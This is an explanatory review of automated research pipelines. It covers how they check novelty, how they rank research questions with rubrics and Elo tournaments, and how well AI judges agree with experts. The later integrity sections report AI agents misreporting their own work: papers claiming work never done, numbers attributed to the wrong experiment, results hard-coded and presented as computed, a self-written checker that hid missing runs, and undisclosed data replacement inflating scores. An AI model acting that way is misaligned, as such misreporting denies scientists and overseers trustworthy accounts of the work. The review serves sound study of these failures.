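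To find out where novelty checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Models given a proposal together with its source recognised the copy about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. OpenScholar and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals they were given, though OpenScholar is not designed for this. The checks therefore failed mainly at finding the earlier paper, even though these proposals should have been easy to catch because each copied only one source.

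Novelty checks can also fail when earlier work uses the same name for an idea. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the first version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o. They asked for ways to make recommender systems use less energy, and supplied a working experiment and two starting ideas that they knew were not new. The system added ten ideas and then labelled all twelve as novel. These included micro-batching, a known technique that splits the data for each training step into smaller pieces, and e-fold cross-validation, one of the two starting ideas. Semantic Scholar had papers on e-fold cross-validation under exactly that name, but the system neither recognised the idea as old nor cited those papers in its manuscript.

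The later steps did not make up for the bad start. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts with a median of five references, and four of those manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Beel and colleagues tested only one field, one dataset and one model, and in earlier trials the system had sometimes rejected an idea as already known, so the result does not show that the check always labels ideas novel. Still, a "novel" label from this version was very weak evidence that an idea was new.

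### Later systems and tests of judgement

Fujimura's system, from October 2026, tries to prevent several of these failures. The agent has to record the first three questions it generates as "obvious" and give them low marks for non-obviousness. It discards or revises a question if an existing method has already addressed the same problem. Fujimura tightened this rule after the agent, in a development run, chose a forecasting method that others had already applied to wastewater. The agent searches for prior work on its top five questions, and a different model with web access then criticises them without seeing which one the agent prefers. After the first draft, a reviewer model from another company searches for prior work again.

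Each extra search is another chance to discover that an idea is old, and models from different developers may not miss the same earlier work. But the agent itself judges whether a question passes, and nothing forces it to apply the rules strictly. In 2007, Kostoff and colleagues required more than this before calling a link a potential discovery. They searched the literature on the problem, the papers citing the proposed solution and the patents, and then asked a specialist.

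Recent benchmarks suggest that it is still worth asking a specialist whether an idea is new. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, collected 1,381 research ideas that experts had scored for novelty from 1 to 5. Language models gave reasons similar to the experts' but often reached the wrong score. On the same benchmark, *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports errors of about one point on average. The best model had a macro-F1 (the average F1 across the five scores) of 17.1 out of 100. Random guessing would get about 20 if all five scores were equally common. The models mostly chose 3 or 4 and almost never correctly identified a 1 or a 5, although those are the ideas a pipeline most needs to drop or pursue. A model's sensible comparison of an idea with earlier work is therefore poor evidence that its novelty score is right.

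Models may favor questions that other models wrote. Sinhahajari and colleagues reconstructed 1,434 questions behind recent computer science papers and had models write alternatives from the same background reading. AI judges rated the generated questions as highly novel and preferred them to the authors' own, especially in side-by-side comparisons. Human experts preferred the authors' questions. The scoring gave the models some advantage because it compared the best of five generated questions with a single human one.

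Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how well six models from late 2025 and early 2026 judged the novelty of submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They kept only the clearest cases: highly rated papers whose reviewers praised their originality, and poorly rated ones whose reviewers disputed it. In a second test, they set the praised papers against ideas that an older model had written from a single prompt. Small changes to the instructions had large effects. For example, telling a model that reviewers had found only one of two ideas novel could reverse its verdict on more than half of the pairs. The same change helped one model and hurt another. Two purpose-built novelty checkers, one of them from The AI Scientist, did worse than the cheapest ordinary model with a plain prompt.

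Giving the judges related papers helped little, whereas Gupta and Pruthi found that retrieval was the weak point, but the two studies set different tasks. Gupta and Pruthi's models had to recognise a disguised copy, which is fairly easy once the original has been found. Sternlicht and colleagues supplied only five abstracts and asked whether an idea was original enough for a top conference. That requires judging how large a step the idea takes beyond earlier work, which even a complete set of papers does not settle. To check their labels, Sternlicht and colleagues had a computer science professor compare 30 pairs of human and generated ideas, 25 of which their strongest judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time and needed about five hours.

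## Ranking research questions

A system that looks for research gaps usually finds more questions than anyone could study. Question ranking orders them by expected worth so that a person or a pipeline can choose among them. The order matters a great deal when the list is long. The program that ranked indirect links to Raynaud's syndrome put fish oil 1,025th, and hardly anyone working down from the top would have reached it.

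Automated research systems commonly rank questions in one of two ways. Some score each question on a rubric, a fixed list of criteria, each with its own scale. Others compare questions two at a time and order them by their wins and losses.

### Scores on a rubric

A rubric can have a single criterion. The pipeline ScientistTwo, for example, sorts its ideas by a novelty score. With several criteria, the system adds up the scores, and it may give some criteria more weight than others:

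total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the question's score on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on.

Fujimura's system, which looks for uses of recent technologies in other fields, scores its questions on a rubric with equal weights. Its research agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. After listing three obvious questions and at least twelve others, the agent works through four steps:

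1. It puts every question through six checks. Does the study need the new technology at all? Has anyone already applied this technology, or an existing method, to the same problem? Does the main result simply follow from definitions or from the way the data came about? Can public records confirm the judgements that the AI makes? Can the agent get access to the technology or its outputs? Which decision would change, and in which direction, for each possible answer? The agent drops a question if it can't get access or can't name a decision. If a question fails any other check, the agent may revise it instead.
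2. It searches for prior work on its five best questions and runs short trials for the best three. It then gives every candidate seven scores from 1 to 5. Five measure the worth of the question: impact, novelty, generality, non-obviousness and unpredictability. The other two measure how feasible the study is and how well the agent could verify its results.
3. It sends the five best questions, without their scores, to a critic, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agent decides which criticisms to accept and can change its scores, but it may not choose a question just because the critic ranked it higher.
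4. It adds up the five scores for the worth of each question and picks the question with the highest total. Before that, it narrows and rescores any question with a feasibility of 2 or less.

A question can't rank first just by being easy, because feasibility is not part of the total. But novelty, non-obviousness and unpredictability all reward some form of surprise, and together they contribute up to 15 of the 25 points, compared with up to 5 for impact.

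Whoever sets the weights can decide which question ranks first, even if the scores stay the same. In an invented example, question A scores 2 for impact, 4 for novelty, 4 for non-obviousness, 3 for generality and 4 for unpredictability, a total of 17. Question B scores 5, 3, 2, 4 and 2 on the same axes, a total of 16. A ranks first, although its answer would matter to few people. If impact counted double, B would rank first by 21 to 19.

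### Pairwise contests and Elo ratings

Comparing questions in pairs avoids the need for absolute scores, which language models are often bad at giving. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked models to predict how reviewers at the ICLR conference had judged about 1,200 submissions. The models' direct predictions were poorly calibrated. But when given an accepted and a rejected submission, both rewritten as proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

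Si and colleagues turned such comparisons into a ranking with a Swiss tournament, a format used in chess. In each of five rounds, they paired proposals that had a similar number of wins and gave a point to the one the model picked, so each proposal's final score was between 0 and 5.

Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses using Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it as a team of agents built on Gemini models. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. One agent then proposes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third compares them in pairs. Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200.

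Before a match between hypotheses A and B, the ratings R(A) and R(B) imply an expected score for A:

E(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

This works as the probability that A wins. After the match, A's rating changes in proportion to the surprise:

new R(A) = R(A) + K × (S(A) − E(A))

S(A) is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. K sets how far one match can move a rating, and 32 is a traditional value in chess.

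Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 is compared with one rated 1400. Its expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. With K set to 32, a win raises its rating by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, to 1224, and lowers its opponent's to 1376. A loss lowers its rating by only about 8 points, to 1192. A good new hypothesis can therefore rise quickly without being compared with every other one.

Co-Scientist saves a lot of computing by comparing only some pairs of hypotheses, since 100 hypotheses form 4,950 pairs. It gives priority to comparisons that involve new or highly rated hypotheses and tends to pair similar ones. For the best hypotheses, the model simulates a scientific debate over several turns before picking a winner, while it compares lower-ranked ones in a single turn. Gottweis and colleagues found that with a simple comparison prompt, an earlier Gemini model tended to favour whichever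 hypothesis was presented second. The debate format almost removed this bias.

Another agent rewrites, combines or simplifies the leading hypotheses. The new versions enter the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad revision can displace a good idea only by beating it.

Newer systems also use this method. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a biology system that compares hypotheses on four criteria, including novelty and testability, and selects the top four in each round. The system then tests their predictions against patient data. It sensibly uses the ratings only to decide what to test first.

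A high Elo rating means only that a hypothesis tends to beat its rivals when the same judge compares them. Whatever one hypothesis gains in a match, the other loses, so if all of them start at 1200, the average stays at 1200 whether the ideas are brilliant or worthless. Rubric scores at least allow a system to conclude that every candidate is weak. Elo ratings also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B for its novelty, B beats C for its feasibility and C beats A for its importance.

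### How well Co-Scientist's ratings worked

Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Co-Scientist treated each question as a research goal and ranked its own answers. Answers with higher ratings were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. But every GPQA question has a known answer, so the test doesn't measure whether the ratings identify research questions worth asking.

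They also asked biomedical experts to rank outputs from Co-Scientist and three ordinary models for 11 research goals that the experts had written. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would average 2.5, so the advantage is slight, and it is based on only 11 goals.

Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence. Oncologists reviewed the 30 highest-ranked proposals for using existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and chose five. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The oncologists then chose three compounds from candidates with no earlier evidence of working against this cancer, and one, KIRA6, also inhibited leukaemia cells. In one leukaemia cell line, it reached half its maximum effect at an eighteenth of the concentration that non-cancerous cells required.

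That is a good result for about four hours of an expert's time. But it does not show how much the ranking helped, because specialists made the final choice and all the drugs tested came from the top of the list, with no low-ranked drugs for comparison.

In another test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile genetic elements spread among many species of bacteria. They had found the answer but not yet published it. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the elements use the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. But the researchers had supplied the question and already knew that it had an interesting answer. Co-Scientist mostly ranks possible answers to a question that a scientist has set, and such a ranking is easier to check than a ranking of questions.

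### One sentence can change the whole list

Any ranking depends on the pool of candidate questions, and small changes in the instructions can change that pool completely. Fujimura developed the system described above over 13 runs and recorded what the agent proposed in each.

| Run | What the instructions said about the area | What the candidates were about | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
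| 1 | Nothing | Mathematics (2 of 2) | An exact calculation for a version of the birthday problem |
| 4 | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | AI or tools for AI agents (9 of 16) | Silent errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| 6 | Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | AI behaviour or research practice (16 of 19) | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
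| 9 | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | Computer systems (11 of 15) | A way to rank documents in a search |
| 11 | No set field, but a suggestion to work on societal problems with open data | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water |

With no guidance, the agent thought of two questions, picked one and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. In run 10, which again set the field to computer science, 7 of the 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. The instructions placed similar kinds of limits on the run, so the agent seems to have taken those topics from its own working conditions.

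Fujimura calls these results observations, not controlled comparisons, because the model and other parts of the instructions also changed between runs. The cleanest comparison is between runs 9 and 11, which used the same model in the same environment. None of the candidates in run 11 matched any from the two runs before it. The person who wrote one sentence about societal problems probably influenced the final topic more than all the scoring that followed.

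### Five runs with nothing filtered out

Fujimura then stopped changing the system and reported five consecutive runs in which nobody chose the questions or discarded results. The first was a pilot that Fujimura decided to count after seeing three of the later results, a change of plan he or she discloses in the report.

Across the five runs, the agent wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment. It chose to study the following:

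- whether satellite data can reveal one-year changes in tree cover in the United States
- how far published weather forecasts pin down the chance that several places will exceed a temperature threshold together
- where to take repeat samples to measure changes in the diversity of Swiss crops
- how to place training examples so that a mapping program finds small wetlands
- whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water conditions

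Four of the five relied on the same kind of resource, numerical summaries of satellite images that first became available in 2025, although no run had access to the others. The selection rules probably contributed to this overlap, because few recent technologies have both public outputs and public records to check those outputs against. In the last run, the agent dropped its second-best question, about recordings of faint bird calls, because it couldn't access the sound-separation model it needed.

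The critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, and the agent accepted most of them. Its criticisms never changed which question the agent chose, but they improved the studies. For example, the critic pointed out that part of the planned result on temperatures was mathematically guaranteed and so was not a finding.

All five runs produced a complete paper, and a reviewer model reran the analyses in the first drafts and got the same numbers. Two of the main results were negative or null. In the crop study, returning to the same places reduced the error, but predicting no change gave an even lower error.

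Ratings of novelty were low. The reviewer model gave each first draft 2 or 3 out of 5. Two models from other companies, which were given only the final papers, gave average ratings of 3.0 and 2.2. Of their 20 reviews, 19 described the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. Yet the agent had chosen these questions using a total score in which most of the available points were for novelty, non-obviousness and unpredictability.

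All of these ratings came from AI models, and nobody investigated the questions that the agent rejected, so the agent may have chosen the best questions from a weak set. Either way, a high score from the agent that wrote a question was poor evidence that the resulting paper would seem new to anyone else. Fujimura concludes that the system is still weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and does not follow from the design.

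### Do automated judges agree with experts?

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of automated judges with experts. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each preprint's research puzzle, background and hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

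Each author received five of these hypotheses about their own paper and rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their own willingness to pursue it. 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless responses, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

Three AI judges received the same instructions, and none of them had a correlation with the experts above 0.35 on any criterion. At 0.35, one set of ratings accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. The experts marked weak ideas harshly, while the models put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely widened the spread. Such a narrow spread is a serious fault in a ranking tool, which is meant mainly to separate good ideas from bad ones.

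Pairwise comparison helped only slightly. When the judges chose directly between two hypotheses, they agreed with the experts 53 to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their choices also changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its logic. An Elo tournament can average out a judge's random errors over many matches, but it can't correct consistent errors.

The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, with DeepSeek R1's scoring 7.30 against 6.20. Such a bias may do little harm when a pipeline ranks only its own questions, because it raises all of them. But if a scientist enters a question in the same tournament, as Co-Scientist allows, the bias could disadvantage the scientist's question.

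These judges were models from 2025, but more recent evidence is no more encouraging. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites work from August 2026 by Baig, Joren and Benton in which automated judges reproduced expert preferences little better than chance.

A model can learn to do better from experts' choices. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. It learned a score s for each hypothesis so that the probability of an expert preferring A to B is

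P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

On new pairs of hypotheses, the trained model correctly predicted which one an expert would find more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. Independent conference reviewers agree on about 61% of pairs. The comparison is rough because the reviewers were judging finished submissions rather than hypotheses, but the result suggests software can learn a good part of what experts like.

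### Experts are an imperfect standard

The questions experts prefer are not always the ones worth studying. The scientists in the survey were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They considered such hypotheses less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true. Probability of being true counted about two and a half times as much as novelty in their willingness to pursue an idea. Specialists therefore tend to rate questions that lead away from their own work lower, and a model trained on these ratings will learn the same preference.

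Senior scientists did not rate the quality of the AI hypotheses lower, but they were less willing to pursue any of them. All respondents knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so Bao and colleagues cannot separate reactions to the hypotheses from reactions to their source. Willingness to pursue a hypothesis can also depend on money, equipment and time, which have little to do with its scientific worth.

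Other measures of worth may not agree with expert opinion. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), leaders of research groups rated how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. There was weak evidence that ideas based on random pairs of concepts interested them more than ideas based on pairs likely to attract many citations. A pipeline may therefore choose different questions if it ranks them by expected citations rather than by expert interest.

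Experts often disagree about which research ideas are good. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and compared their verdicts on the best and worst ideas, the groups agreed only 56.1% of the time. The best AI judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time. On a similar measure, human reviewers of ICLR papers about language models agreed more often, 71.9% of the time, probably because a finished paper has results to judge.

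### Ideas on paper and ideas in practice

The disagreement about ideas makes it important to test them in practice. Si and colleagues first studied the ideas without carrying them out. They paid 49 researchers in language technology to write one proposal each, on topics such as reducing bias or improving mathematical reasoning, and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which came from the agent.

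The reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a difference that was significant in three statistical tests. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI proposals and 4.68 for the human ones, were too close to show a difference. Most of the human writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so the human proposals were not the researchers' best work.

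The study also tested the agent's ranking by having Si pick 49 proposals by hand from the same pool. Only 17 of these were also in the agent's selection. Si's selection had an average overall score of 5.34, significantly above the human proposals in two of the three tests, while the agent's selection was not significantly above them in any. The pool evidently contained better ideas than the ones the agent ranked highest.

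The agent also wrote many near-duplicates. Of its 4,000 short ideas on each topic, only about 200 remained after these were removed. Newer models may be more varied. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as diverse as those of human authors. But every model they tested rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent, so few such hypotheses would be available to rank. In 90.6% of cases where a paper's authors had proposed one, none of the models did.

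In a second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out ideas from the first one. According to Kanke's summary, the AI ideas, which had been rated more novel on paper, lost their advantage and did not lead to better studies.

The first study offers a likely explanation. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but almost not at all with feasibility (0.10). A proposal that sounds surprising can therefore score well even if its method is impractical or doesn't work. Running the experiment exposes the problem, but most rankings in a research pipeline happen before then.

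### Choosing experiments within a set task

Recent models are much better at a related kind of choice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight tasks typical of AI research, such as selecting training data or adapting a trained model to a new purpose. Each task had a measure of success. Each expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, which separates the choice of experiments from programming skill.

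Each participant had 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

Both times measure how long it took to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

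Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time of the best expert. It completed seven of the eight tasks and refused the other. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is strong evidence that a current model can decide well which experiment to run next. However, Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The best human participants first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

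Choosing an experiment within a set task is a different skill from choosing the task. In Jaffe and Sherburn's setup, every experiment ends with a score, so the model gets quick feedback on its choice and can use it to improve the next one. All the experiments also aim at the same goal, which makes them easy to compare. Someone choosing a research question has neither advantage, and must also decide what would count as success. The value of the answer may take years to become clear, and there is no common scale for comparing a question about wetlands with one about leukaemia.

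When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the measure of success on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, which gives an idea of how much having the measure helps. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the human experts had still had the measure. But real research questions offer even less guidance than this version of the tasks did, and Jaffe and Sherburn list the choice of problems among the things they did not measure.

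The tasks also rewarded skilful use of known methods more than invention. An AI judge sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they departed from published work. Many combined or modified known components, but none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either. The result shows that a participant could beat the experts on these tasks without a new idea, but it does not show that people are more inventive than the models.

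Kanke tested a choice closer to picking a research question. Six current models received seven recent papers on language technology, with no suggested gap or direction. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments and ranked them. Separate agents then ran all the experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. This allowed high-ranked and low-ranked proposals to be compared, which the leukaemia tests did not.

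The experiment a model ranked first turned out to be the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first did about as well. The models mostly ranked experiments in the order they had written them, and they tended to write obvious ones first. The experiments they ranked first were also more likely to turn out as predicted than those they ranked last.

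The AI judges considered 194 of the 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new. They judged that 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. But the models' first choices were sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick. When other instances of the models ranked the same lists using only the paper and the short descriptions, they were less likely than a random ranking to give first place to a non-obvious experiment that went beyond the paper.

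## Methodological consistency and research integrity

After choosing a question, a research pipeline must run the study and report it accurately. Methodological consistency is agreement among a paper's question, method, code, numbers and claims. It makes a paper look rigorous, even if the study lacks other properties that rigour requires.

### Five properties of a rigorous study

Suppose a paper reports that a new way of training neural networks reached 84% accuracy, averaged over ten runs, while the baseline reached 81%. It concludes that the new method helps networks handle unfamiliar problems. Before relying on this, a careful reader would want to know five things:

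1. Do the numbers match the logs? The 84% should be the average of the ten runs and not, say, the best of them.
2. Does the code match the described method? If the paper describes a new penalty term, the program that produced the 84% has to apply it.
3. Can someone else rerun the study? They need the code, data and settings, and should get about the same result.
4. Can the design answer the question? If the test problems also appear in the training data, no score can show how the network handles unfamiliar ones.
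5. Does the conclusion follow from the results? A gain on one small dataset does not show that the method helps networks in general.

Readers can usually judge from a paper alone whether its conclusion follows, assuming the reported results are true. A full description of the experiment may also reveal a bad design, but less reliably. In The AI Scientist's paper on compositional regularisation, people found the overlap between training and test questions only when they read the code.

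Answering the first three questions requires the artefacts. A reader can catch some wrong numbers by arithmetic, such as an average that does not match the rows of its table, but cannot detect a false number that is consistent with the others. The logs show what each run produced, and the code shows which method produced it. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) looks for two kinds of fabrication: a described method that differs from the code, and reported results that differ from what the code produces when someone runs it. A rerun that matches the reported results does not show that they are correct, because it also reproduces any mistake in the code.

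Experts notice some false claims. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave human reviewers ten AI-written papers that automated reviewers had accepted. The human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. The pipelines that produced these papers mostly used older models such as GPT-4o.

### Into the Unknown

Agents still often report their own work inaccurately, even when a scientist has chosen the direction. The benchmark *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) collects 15 follow-up directions from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff at US national laboratories. Each direction extends one of the scientist's own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published the follow-up, and an agent could do all the work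 on a computer. Some directions were to develop a better method. Others were more open, such as finding how much hardware noise a certain quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

The scientists also said what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and detailed checklists, to which the scientists made 112 edits. The checklists cover three conditions:

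- Integrity: the paper describes the work truthfully, and its results trace to the records.
- Completeness: the submission includes all the required files, analyses and records.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's own conditions for success.

The agents were told all these conditions in advance. They had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, ample computing power and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the scaffold could restart it up to five times to review and improve its work.

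Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed on integrity and none met all three conditions. Only one submission was complete, and none was sufficient. A submission had to pass every check to meet a condition, so Lee and colleagues also counted how many passed at least 90% of the checks:

| Agent (15 submissions each) | Integrity, every check | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
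|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| The other six, combined (90 submissions) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The strict standard is hard to meet. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the published grades and found 2,376 integrity checks, or about 18 per submission. The submissions failed 469 of them, about 20%. If an agent passes each check independently with probability p, it passes all 18 with probability p¹⁸, which is about 70% when p is 98% but only 15% when p is 90%.

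A submission could therefore fail on integrity for anything from an experiment that never took place to one wrong detail. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. In one of the milder cases, a paper reported 400 passes through the training data where the logs showed 320. In a more serious case, the paper described a physical model with a term that the final simulation never used. Outright cheating was rare. Only two submissions contained results that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed.

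Many of the completeness failures were also record-keeping failures. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a dated plan from before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. The scientific failures are harder to excuse. The analysis or explanation was inadequate in 104 submissions, and 83 submissions missed targets the scientist had set.

Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that the work was done or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program. The checker therefore missed the omission and reported that all 41 scheduled runs were complete, although four planned experiments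 had never started.

In 34 cases, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying again. Such reporting can be honest, so a paper can meet the standard for integrity and still not deliver what the scientist asked for.

### Testing the AI judge

The grader was GPT-6 Astra, the same model that ran the best-performing agent. It graded every submission four times, and a submission passed a check only if at least three of the four verdicts were passes.

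Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of the original papers' authors. Each author read three AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them. The authors made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had achieved their goals. The checklists covered all 41, and the judge agreed with every one. The authors also made 133 criticisms of the kind they would raise as reviewers. The checklists covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with 83% of those covered. Of 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact, the checklists covered 75%, and the judge agreed with 64% of those covered.

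This is good evidence that the judge detects when a paper has missed its goal. But Lee and colleagues did not ask the authors to check the integrity verdicts, which would have meant going through code and logs. The comparison also started from criticisms, so it could not measure how often the judge finds fault where an expert would not.

The judge's grades were fairly consistent. When it graded 52 submissions four times each, 86.5% received the same overall grade every time. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, only 57.7% did.

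Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and checklists. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed six. Both judges found the fewest faults in OpenAI's agents, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra came first merely because it was grading its own work. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, which also made it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The count of 114 failures therefore depends on the judge, but the finding that most submissions fail is better supported, since even the more lenient judge failed 18 of the 30.

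### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also looked at where the wrong numbers came from. Two of the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and found that 211 of the numbers were actual results. They could trace 158 of these to the right entry in the agent's files. Of the other 53, they found 47 only in the wrong place, such as under a different experiment or measure, and could not find six at all. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers exist somewhere in the files.

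One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline's score. Another reported a standard deviation as an error, and others presented the result of a single run as an average. In each case, the paper misdescribed a real number. Attributing the baseline's score to the new method can lead a paper to claim an improvement that did not occur.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is attributing a number to the wrong source, not inventing one. Their examples support this, but the figure of four in five is weaker evidence than it seems. The files contain so many numbers that 88% of deliberately wrong values also matched something in them. The researchers would therefore usually have found a match for an invented number and labelled it as misattributed. For example, one paper's figure of 1.57 for the extra operations in a quantum circuit matched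 only a line recording how many seconds a step took.

For the same reason, it is almost useless to check whether a number appears anywhere in the files. That test accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper (C) with the words attached to a matching entry, such as its label and file name (E):

score = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

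Here |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words across both. The program certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The researchers had traced 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But the program certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a number without a certificate is not necessarily wrong.

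Across 99 submissions, the program certified on average 76% of the numbers reported by GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those reported by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other agents. It certified 14% for Claude Opus 5.5, although the official judge had rated that agent's integrity highly. The judge may have checked mainly a few headline numbers, which Claude Opus 5.5 tends to get right. A reader who spot-checks the main table could form the same favourable impression.

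### Flaws that stay out of the paper

A study can also mislead when every number is reported correctly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests for four flaws that can cause this in the second version of The AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, a system that carries out research ideas supplied by people. It uses an invented task that no model could have met in training, in which the goal is to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

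The first flaw is a poor choice of benchmark. Luo and colleagues offered 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty and asked each system to choose four. When The AI Scientist was given the best existing score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it was not. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of runs. In both cases, a reader of the finished paper would see four reasonable-looking benchmarks but not how the system had picked them.

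In a test for data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training, 20 or 30% of the test examples were given the wrong label, so a method without leakage could score only about 80 or 70%. Neither system used the test data for training. But The AI Scientist reported scores between 97 and 100% in four of its 20 runs, after cutting down the supplied data or replacing it with its own, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

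Luo and colleagues also looked for misuse of metrics. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the test data so that one gave better scores. Neither system systematically chose that measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the instructions, while The AI Scientist sometimes replaced both measures with others.

The clearest problem was selection after the fact, or trying several methods on the test data and reporting the one that did best. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a pipeline tests each on its own set of 1,000 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the best of the 20 scores will average nearly 73%. A paper that reports only that score will show a gain of almost three points that does not exist, even though the reported number matches the experiment log.

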